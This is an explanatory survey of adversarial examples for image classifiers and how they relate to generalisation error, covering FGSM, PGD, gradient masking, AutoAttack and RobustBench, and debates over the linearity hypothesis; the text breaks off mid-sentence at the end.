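# Adversarial examples, gradient-based attacks and generalisation error

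## What are adversarial examples and generalisation error?

An adversarial example is an input, changed within a small stated limit, that a machine-learning model misclassifies even though the correct label has not changed. In the standard case, an image classifier labels a photograph correctly but mislabels an altered copy, often with high confidence, although a person sees the same object in both and often cannot tell them apart. Generalisation error is a model's error rate on new data from the same source as its training data, and is the usual measure of whether the model has learned anything beyond its training examples.

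Image classifiers can have low generalisation error and still fail on adversarial examples. Researchers have debated how the two are connected since 2013, but they have neither settled the question nor removed the weakness. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) describe this weakness as a major failure that has persisted through a decade of work.

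### A classifier and its two gradients

A computer represents a colour image as a list of numbers, x, with three numbers for each pixel. Much of the research relies on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Its images are 32 by 32 pixels, so each is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A neural network passes x through several layers of arithmetic that use many adjustable numbers, called the weights, θ, and produces a probability for each class. Its answer, f(x), is the class with the highest probability. The loss J(θ, x, y) measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to y, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

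Training computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, with the images held fixed, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the input. This is the input gradient, ∇ₓJ, and it has one number for each entry of the image. If the number for the red brightness of some pixel is 0.3, then raising that brightness by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.003. This increase is small, but an image has thousands of entries and the attacker can change all of them at once. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) notes that backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradients for training, also computes the input gradient efficiently. Two widely used attacks use the input gradient. The fast gradient sign method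 (FGSM) takes a single step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones.

### How small is small?

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest allowed size of δ, the attacker's change to the image, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest component, ignoring sign. The ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared components.

An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. Under a budget of ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, every colour value in the image can change by at most 8 levels, so a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Salvatore and colleagues call this budget the most common setting for CIFAR images.

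The two norms can rank the same changes in opposite order. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8 levels gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.031 and an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. Changing only one value, from 0 to 255, gives a size of 1 in both norms, which is far larger than the uniform shift in ℓ∞ but smaller in ℓ2. A claim that a model is robust therefore means little unless it includes the norm and the budget.

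Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier has no good reason to react to differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, because an 8-bit image discards them. Their best-known demonstration, on photographs, used ε = 0.007. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, they allowed 0.25, because people can still read the digits. This argument about precision doesn't justify budgets as large as 0.25 or 8/255, which rest on a judgement that the altered image still deserves its original label. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, state this openly as an assumption. It is needed because a classifier would be right to answer "7" if the change had turned a 3 into a genuine 7.

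### The discovery

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network output l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every entry of x + r between 0 and 1.

The second condition keeps the result a valid image. Solving this exactly is impractical for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss measured against the wrong label l, varying the weighting to find a small change that still produced l. They used box-constrained L-BFGS, which follows the gradient and uses successive gradients to estimate how the loss curves.

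The search succeeded on networks of quite different kinds. In one set of photographs, the network classified every altered copy as "ostrich". The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On MNIST, a root-mean-square change of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy on the altered digits to zero, but about half the digits were still classified correctly after random noise had made them hard for a person to read.

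Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made for one model can fool another, which is called transfer. They split the MNIST training set into two halves with no image in common and trained networks on each. Adversarial examples made for a network from one half produced error rates of 5% to 8% on networks from the other half, against 2% to 3% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations to a root-mean-square size of 0.1, the error rates rose to between 22% and 50%, while noise of that size still caused under 3%. Transfer was partial even with the larger perturbations, but it exceeded the effect of noise at both sizes, so a network's adversarial examples cannot be wholly an accident of the particular images in its training set.

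"Intriguing properties of neural networks" suggests that adversarial examples may occupy rare "pockets" of input space. These regions have such low probability that random sampling around an image almost never hits them, but an optimiser can find them. The paper compares adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line even though a point picked at random has probability zero of being rational. The comparison cannot be exact, because a network's output varies continuously with its input. An image that the network classifies correctly by some margin therefore has at least a tiny neighbourhood of correctly classified images around it, so errors cannot come arbitrarily close. The weaker claim that an error lies within a short distance of nearly every image still stands.

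The pocket hypothesis fits the noise experiments better than it fits transfer, since isolated pockets in one network give no obvious reason for errors in another. Ford and colleagues later found more evidence against it when they plotted two-dimensional slices through image space. An error reached by random noise and an error reached by PGD lay in the same connected region, whose edge looked nearly straight.

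A second group, working in computer security, developed the same kind of attack. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) studied support vector machines (an older family of classifiers) and small neural networks. They set a maximum distance from the original input and used gradient descent to minimise the classifier's score for "malicious", returning to the allowed region whenever a step left it. Szegedy and colleagues had instead chosen a wrong answer and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. Limiting the change and maximising the classifier's error has since become the more common approach.

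Biggio's team illustrated the method by altering a handwritten 3 until a classifier labelled it 7, then turned to malicious PDF files. Deleting content from a PDF can break it, so the attack could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were enough to get most malicious files past a linear support vector machine. An attacker with no access to the classifier could do almost as well by training a substitute on 100 files and attacking that instead. This is an early case of transfer. The team's neural networks appeared much harder to evade, but largely because the score was nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so gradient descent had no direction to follow. Adding a term that pulled the search towards legitimate files helped it get past the flat regions.

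In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards institute NIST (2025) credits the two groups with independent discoveries. It dates the earliest known attacks of this general kind to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and adversarial examples for the linear classifiers used in spam filters to 2004.

### Four error rates

"Generalisation error" has two meanings. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines it as the expected error over the whole underlying distribution, which researchers cannot compute exactly and so estimate by the error on a held-out test set. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) uses the term for test error minus training error. Both definitions give the same estimate when training error is zero. For example, one of the paper's networks classified 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 89.05% of the test images correctly,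 which gives 10.95% on either definition. Under adversarial attack, training error is often above zero, so the two values differ. It is clearer to keep "generalisation error" for the textbook quantity and to call the difference between test and training error the "generalisation gap".

Error, accuracy and the generalisation gap each have a counterpart under attack. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) defines robust error as the probability that some input within the budget around a random example makes the model answer wrongly. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. Robust error can never be lower than ordinary error, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged. The robust generalisation gap is robust error on test data minus robust error on training data.

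An invented model shows how far these can diverge:

| Error rate | Unperturbed images | Worst perturbation within ε |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 0% | 10% |
| Test images | 5% | 50% |
| Gap (test minus training) | 5 points | 40 points |

The test error is 5%, the generalisation gap is 5 points, the robust error is 50% and the robust generalisation gap is 40 points. This classifier is good by the usual standard, but under attack it fails on half of new images and only a tenth of its training images, so much of its robustness has not carried over to new data. A small robust gap doesn't prove that a network is safe, because a network that an attacker can fool on every training and test image has a robust gap of zero.

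Schmidt and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, which is called adversarial training. The network's robust accuracy was 47% on test images, about 50 percentage points lower than on training images. Its accuracy on unperturbed test images was about 87%.

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack. No one can check every image within the budget, so evaluators run the strongest attacks available and count the images the model still classifies correctly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might fool the model on more images. The gap also depends on the attack. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) defines it separately for each attack, as robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy, and by default reports it for PGD with ten steps.

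### Few errors, yet one near every image

The error set, E, is the set of all inputs that a model misclassifies. Test error estimates the probability that a random natural image falls inside E. Robust error is the probability that a random natural image lies within distance ε of E. The puzzle, as Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) describe it in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, is that the error set of a very accurate model is small, yet most images are very close to it.

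Salvatore and colleagues examined a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unperturbed test images. Its robust accuracy was 0%, meaning that the attacks found an error near every image tested.

A classifier can have low test error but high robust error. Suppose a sheet of paper is ruled with lines 0.05 mm thick, one every millimetre. Ink covers 5% of the sheet, so a pin dropped at random hits ink one time in twenty, but no point is more than half a millimetre from a line. Test error corresponds to the share of the sheet covered by ink, and robust error to the share within a given distance of ink. Schmidt and colleagues likewise point out that a classifier can have adversarial examples and still generalise well in the ordinary sense, so long as those examples have little total probability under the data distribution.

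Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, argues in his *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) that a network fooled by adversarial examples is doing what its designers trained it to do. Even ten million training images are few compared with the size of the space they lie in, and they leave wide gaps around each one. Training rewards correct answers on the images themselves, but not smooth behaviour between them.

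That explains how vulnerability and low test error can coexist. Whether one causes the other is a separate matter, and the statement that adversarial examples are "linked to generalisation error" can mean any of several things:

- Networks are vulnerable because they overfit their training data, an early suggestion that Goodfellow and colleagues rejected and that sits badly with good results on held-out images.
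- Any test error above zero, however small, forces errors to lie close to most inputs when the data are high-dimensional, as Gilmer and colleagues proved for one synthetic dataset.
- A model's error rate under random noise predicts how near its closest adversarial example lies, which is the position of Ford and colleagues.
- Adversarial examples that stay among natural inputs are much like ordinary test errors on difficult cases, a view that draws support from a controlled visual task studied by Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*.
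- Networks reach low test error partly by using patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse, so that vulnerability comes with good generalisation.
- Robustness itself generalises poorly, so that a model can resist attack on its training images and fail on new ones, a difficulty that *Does Order Matter* (2026) calls persistent.
- Training for robustness alters ordinary test error, for the better in an early MNIST experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues and for the worse according to NIST, which describes an inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

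Some of these seem to conflict. If test error makes adversarial examples unavoidable, accuracy and robustness should rise together, yet several groups have found that training for robustness reduces accuracy. Ford and colleagues see no necessary conflict, because test error may set an upper limit on robustness that current classifiers are far from reaching.

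## How does a small step along the gradient flip a network's decision?

An attacker who knows a network's weights can work out a damaging change to an image from a single gradient calculation. The method relies on an approximation: close to any one image x, the loss behaves almost like a straight-line function of the pixel values. Write g for the input gradient ∇ₓJ at x, and gᵢ for its entry for pixel value i. For a small change δ,

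J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The first term on the right is the loss on the original image, which the attacker can't alter. The attacker therefore wants to make the sum g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ as large as possible within the budget.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the other entries do, so the attacker can choose them one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. Together these choices give

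δ = ε · sign(g),

which raises the estimated loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gᵢ. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. The attacker then clips any pixel value that has left the valid range.

Under an ℓ2 budget, the squares of the δᵢ can add up to at most ε², so a larger change to one pixel leaves less for the rest. The estimated increase in loss is largest when δ points in the same direction as the gradient, which gives δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂ and an increase of ε‖g‖₂. Suppose an image had only two pixels, with gradient entries of 0.12 and 0.05. The best ℓ∞ step moves both pixels by the full ε, but the best ℓ2 step moves the first by 0.92ε and the second by 0.38ε. The ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing a pixel that matters little doesn't reduce how much the other can change.

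### How tiny changes add up

The arithmetic is easy to follow in a linear classifier, which computes a score s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where b is a constant and a positive score means the right class. In logistic regression, the standard linear model for two classes, the probability of the right class is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The loss rises as the score falls, so the FGSM step subtracts ε from every pixel with a positive weight and adds ε to every pixel with a negative one. This lowers the score by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of pixels. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

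An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, a step of ε = 0.25 changes each pixel's contribution to the score by 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025. All 784 changes push the score in the same direction, so it moves by 1.96. An image with a score of 1.0 ends at −0.96, and the probability of the right class falls from 0.73 to 0.28.

If the attack is replaced with random noise that adds or subtracts 0.25 at each pixel, independently and with equal probability, each contribution still has size 0.0025, but the positive and negative contributions largely cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.0025 × √784 = 0.07, so the attack moves the score 28 times as far as typical noise. To push the score below zero, the sum would have to be more than 14 standard deviations from its average. Both perturbations change every pixel by 0.25, so they have the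 same size in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. They differ only in their pattern of signs, and random sampling will almost never produce one that flips the decision.

The ratio between the two effects is √n when all the weights have the same size, which is about 55 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image. The absolute effect, εmn, grows in proportion to n only if the weights don't shrink as the number of inputs rises. Experiments are needed to establish how far, if at all, deep networks follow this linear pattern.

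### The first results, and why the errors were confident

Logistic regression's score is linear, so FGSM finds the worst possible step within the ℓ∞ budget without approximation. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on unperturbed digits and 99% on digits perturbed with ε = 0.25.

Goodfellow's team then tried the step on all ten digits with the same budget. Softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to many classes, misclassified 99.9% of the altered test digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of images at ε = 0.1 and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. This ε isn't comparable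 with the 8/255 used today, because the team had rescaled the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5 before attacking them.

Training with random noise gave almost no protection. The maxout network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM digits after training with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel. With noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, it misclassified 90.4%, slightly more than with no noise. We would expect this from the dot-product argument, because such noise has an expected effect of zero on a linear score and the network seldom meets a difficult input.

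The high confidence comes from the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each class's score and dividing each result by their sum. The difference between two scores therefore sets the odds between the two classes. A difference of 3 gives odds of about 20 to 1, and a difference of 5 gives about 150 to 1. FGSM takes the full step allowed by ε even when a smaller one would cross the decision boundary, so it can leave the wrong class well ahead. In the linear example, doubling ε to 0.5 would lower the score to −2.92 and raise the wrong class's probability to 0.95.

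Deep networks behaved similarly along the FGSM direction. Goodfellow and colleagues took an image of a 4, varied ε, and plotted the maxout network's score for each of the ten digits. The scores followed nearly straight segments, the wrong answers held over a wide range of ε, and the predictions became more extreme as ε grew. A softmax probability compares the classes with one another and does not measure whether the input resembles the training data. A radial basis function network, whose scores fall off with distance from a learned centre, also misclassified over half of the FGSM digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%.

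The network's confidence in its wrong answer also depends on the attacker's goal. A search for the smallest successful change, such as the one Szegedy and colleagues ran, tends to stop just past the decision boundary, where the two leading classes are nearly tied.

### From one step to many

The straight-line estimate is reliable only near x. Further away the gradient changes, and some of its entries change sign, so a full-size step computed at x can push some pixels the wrong way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Under an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

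1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the allowed region: reset any value more than ε from its original to the nearest allowed value, and clip anything outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then start again from other random points if there is time, and count the attack as successful if any run fools the network.

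In symbols, xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y))), where Π is the projection. FGSM is the special case of a single step of size ε from x. Under an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient rather than its sign, and the projection shortens δ to length ε if it is longer.

With a budget of 8 levels, a colour value of 100 can move anywhere between 92 and 108. If the random start is 103, each step is 2 and the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection resets to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this budget and step size on CIFAR-10, with seven steps during training and up to 20 in the tests.

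One step can be enough to fool an undefended network. An MNIST network that Mądry's team trained in the ordinary way fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3. One step is a much poorer test of an adversarially trained network. The team's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. On MNIST, their adversarially trained network kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM but 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts, so FGSM missed more than half of the errors possible within the same limit on perturbation size. At small ε, the loss is often close enough to linear for the two attacks to find similar examples.

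A gradient search can get stuck at a local maximum, a point where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby but not the highest in the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues examined how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points, roughly as far apart as randomly chosen points in the region, yet the final losses were nearly equal. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist, but their restarts did not find any.

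Robust accuracy measures only whether an attack eventually succeeds. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained to recognise clothing. Adversarially trained networks with quite different robust accuracies had similar loss curves, and their gradients stayed about equally aligned from step to step. The number of steps before the first wrong answer distinguished the networks better. The study used one small architecture and one easy dataset, so it is only weak evidence about larger models, but it gives a reason not to infer robustness from a smooth loss curve.

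### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

PGD may fail to fool a network because no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget, or because following the gradient didn't find one that does. Both cases count equally towards measured robust accuracy, so it is only an upper bound on the true value.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving, for a given image, that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's answer. This bound is often far below the true value, especially when the network was trained without certification.

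Researchers use the term "gradient masking" for a defence that leaves the attacker without a useful gradient while adversarial examples remain. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the nine relied on hiding the gradient, in one of three ways, and the team found a way round each:

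- **Shattered gradients.** The defence includes an operation with no usable derivative, such as a clean-up step that processes the image before the network classifies it. The attacker runs the defence as designed to get the output, but when computing the gradient replaces the awkward operation with a smooth approximation. A clean-up step returns roughly the image it received, so the attacker can often pretend that it does nothing.
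- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence changes the image or the network at random on each run, so a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence runs a long repeated calculation before it answers, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or blows up on the way back through it. The attacker searches over a different set of variables, chosen so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the calculation.

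These attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Without the adversarial training that some of the designers had added, accuracy fell to 0% for four of the defences, below 10% for two, and to 55% for the last. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not depend on a hidden gradient, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 47%.

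Athalye and colleagues also listed checks for a hidden gradient. Many small steps should do better than one large step, and an attacker who can see the weights should do better than one who can't. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. Success should rise with the budget and reach 100% when there is no limit. An evaluation that fails any of these checks has probably used a weak attack. Mądry and colleagues cited an earlier defence paper that used only FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier could reach 70% accuracy.

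A gradient can also disappear without any special defence. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced some failures of PGD to the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the right class's probability. The gradient of this loss approaches zero as that probability approaches 1. Suppose the right class leads its only rival by a score of 2, which gives it a probability of 0.88. Multiplying all scores by 10 changes none of the network's decisions, but the lead becomes 20, the rival's probability drops to about two in a billion, and the input gradient becomes nearly six million times smaller. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so this would not matter in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds very small numbers to zero, and the sign is lost.

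Croce and Hein showed this effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence in which nearly all gradient entries were zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing the network's classifications, and PGD then found many more errors.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the evaluator to tune.

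Two of the attacks in AutoAttack are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They begin with large steps of 2ε, check progress at set points, and halve the step if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. One version uses the ordinary loss. The other uses a ratio of differences between scores, which doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. This second version targets, in turn, each of the nine wrong classes that the network scores highest.

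The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's scores, not its gradient, so hiding the gradient doesn't stop it. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

The table shows robust accuracy for four of the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested, all with ℓ∞ budgets of about 8/255. One is from Mądry's team, and the others are defences from groups led by Atzmon (2019), Pang (2020) and Xiao (2020).

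| Network | Unperturbed | PGD, ordinary loss | PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

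On Mądry's network, the three gradient-based attacks give similar results, as expected when the gradient is informative. On each of the other networks, at least one attack fails badly. PGD with the ordinary loss would have put the robust accuracy of Pang's defence at 89.48%, when it was actually zero. On Xiao's network, FAB found no errors beyond those the network already made on unperturbed images, while the attack that uses no gradient did best.

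AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 networks. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. In the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the original result, which had taken 180 restarts to reach. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

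### The RobustBench protocol

RobustBench, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched in 2020, is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. The attacker is assumed to have full knowledge of the network. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and 4/255 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The two CIFAR datasets also have ℓ2 leaderboards with a budget of 0.5. The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves rather than rely on scores reported by a defence's designers. To save time, they run each of the four attacks only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

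The benchmark excludes networks whose input gradient is generally zero, networks that give random answers, and networks that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. These categories correspond closely to the three ways Athalye and colleagues described for hiding a gradient. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs usually make the attack harder to run without making the network much more robust, and that no standard test handles them reliably. They accept that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, since a robust network of an excluded type could not appear on it. They say they will relax the rules if a reliable test becomes available.

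Designers can also fit their defences to a fixed test. RobustBench therefore accepts results from adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs for a specific defence, and lists the lowest robust accuracy found so far alongside AutoAttack's figure. AutoAttack also displays a warning when its result may be unreliable. Adaptive attacks require skill. Croce and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and others, who broke many defences even though the designers had tried to attack them adaptively.

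### Evaluation in 2026

A leaderboard with one budget shows robust accuracy at only one value of ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, propose plotting robust accuracy against ε, using attacks that look for the smallest successful change to each image. Robust accuracy at any budget is then the share of images for which that change is larger than the budget. They combined several such attacks, divided a fixed number of passes through the network among them according to how much each one helped on 17 defences, and tested the combination on 13 others.

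The ranking of the defences depended heavily on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack's rankings at ten budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under the ℓ2 norm, and all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two under ℓ∞. But they saw only one pair of defences change places under ℓ∞ above the standard budget, which suggests that most of the reordering in that norm happens at smaller budgets. The ranking also depended on the norm. The CIFAR-10 defence with the best ℓ∞ curve was in the bottom half for every other norm they tried.

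AutoAttack's individual scores were more reliable than its rankings. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, the new attacks were slightly weaker than AutoAttack, leaving robust accuracy on the 13 held-out defences 0.2 points higher on average. Under ℓ2 they were stronger, lowering it by 1.5 points on average, with the largest reductions on ImageNet, where one defence fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. AutoAttack's ℓ∞ scores are therefore unlikely to be far wrong for defences with informative gradients, but some of its ℓ2 scores on ImageNet have been several points too high. Every attack in the new set relies on gradients, so, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge, the set can't fairly test a defence that hides them.

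With this approach, it also takes less computation to reject a weak defence. Further searching can only find smaller successful changes, so the measured curve can fall but never rise. If a new defence scores below an established one after a short attack, and the established one has been tested with the full attack, a longer attack cannot reverse the result. A new defence that scores higher after a short attack must still be tested with the full one before anyone can call it stronger.

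## Are networks vulnerable because they behave almost linearly?

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Earlier speculation had blamed extreme nonlinearity, which would let a network's outputs swing wildly between one training image and the next. Goodfellow's team replied that designers deliberately use nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so its response is a straight line on either side of zero. Maxout units also consist of straight pieces, and designers try to keep S-shaped units near the middle of the S, where the curve is almost straight. If the whole network is also nearly linear, small changes to thousands of pixels add up in its output as they do in a linear classifier.

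Goodfellow and colleagues also rejected overfitting as the cause. An overfitted network has learned accidents of its training images, so its mistakes on other images should be random, and two such networks should rarely make the same ones. But adversarial examples transfer between networks, which often give them the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. Because learning algorithms generalise, that classifier ends up with nearly the same weights whichever sample of the data it learns from. On this account, adversarial examples transfer because the networks generalise well.

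### The tests of 2014

An ensemble of 12 maxout networks gave almost no protection against adversarial examples, which suggests that these examples don't come from quirks of individual networks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained the networks on MNIST with different random seeds and attacked the ensemble with FGSM at ε = 0.25. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the altered digits, compared with 89.4% for a single maxout network. When the attack targeted only one member, the ensemble still misclassified 87.9%. A generative model, which learns what digits look like as well as how to label them, misclassified 97.5%.

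Moving inputs along the FGSM direction produced long stretches of wrong answers, which was evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. If the loss is roughly linear, any large enough step that has a positive dot product with the gradient should cause an error, so errors would fill broad regions. This would explain why adversarial examples are easy to find and why one perturbation can work on several images.

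The radial basis function (RBF) network provided a contrast, mainly in its low confidence when wrong. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacks, but its average confidence on those errors was 1.2%, against 60.6% on unperturbed digits. RBF units also generalise poorly, and when Goodfellow's team tried deeper models with a similarly local response, those that resisted attack couldn't fit even their training data well. The team saw a tension between making networks easy to train and making them resist attack.

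To test whether deep networks resemble linear classifiers, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to two simpler models, softmax regression and an RBF network. When both the maxout network and the simpler model erred, softmax regression chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. The difference fits the linear explanation. But 54.3% is also high for a model chosen for its nonlinearity, since there are nine wrong digits to choose from. The team inferred that the RBF network has a linear component of its own. Another possibility is that some altered digits look more like one wrong digit than the others. The team claimed only that linear behaviour explains a significant share of the errors the models shared.

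### A linear classifier without adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, built a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. Its images measure 100 by 100 pixels. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine (SVM) separated the classes perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. An attacker has to brighten the black half past mid-grey to reverse the classifier's answer. Making the classifier as confident in the new answer as it was in the old one turns that half white, so the image becomes a genuine member of the other class. The problem is artificial, but it shows that linear behaviour in many dimensions is not sufficient for adversarial examples.

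Tanay and Griffin also disputed the argument that linear classifiers are vulnerable because an attack's effect on the score grows with the number of pixels. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as that number grows, the score itself grows in the same proportion, so the attack's effect relative to the score does not increase. Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear SVM at each size. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits required a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, or roughly 0.16 per pixel in each case, although the large images had 51 times as many pixels.

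The appearance of the perturbations was another reason to doubt the linear explanation. On MNIST, linear classifiers that separate 3s from 7s fail under easily visible changes that resemble the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, whereas GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, fails under faint, fine-grained noise. The failure of logistic regression on MNIST is therefore weak evidence about deep networks.

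### The tilt of the boundary

Tanay and Griffin proposed that vulnerability depends on the angle between the decision boundary and the data manifold, the thin part of image space that natural images occupy. A boundary can separate these images correctly and still tilt so far that it lies close to all of them.

Suppose a quantity a is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, while a second quantity b is almost exactly zero in every natural image. The scores a and a + 10b then classify natural images identically. An attacker who starts at a = 1 has to change the image by more than 1 to flip the sign of the first score, but can flip the sign of the second by lowering b by slightly more than 0.1.

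Tanay and Griffin measured tilt from a baseline, the classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearer average. Its boundary lies at right angles to the line between the two averages. If another boundary passes through the same midpoint at an angle θ to the baseline, its distance from each class average is smaller by a factor of cos θ. For normally distributed data, increasing the tilt from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the classification of a share of images equal to

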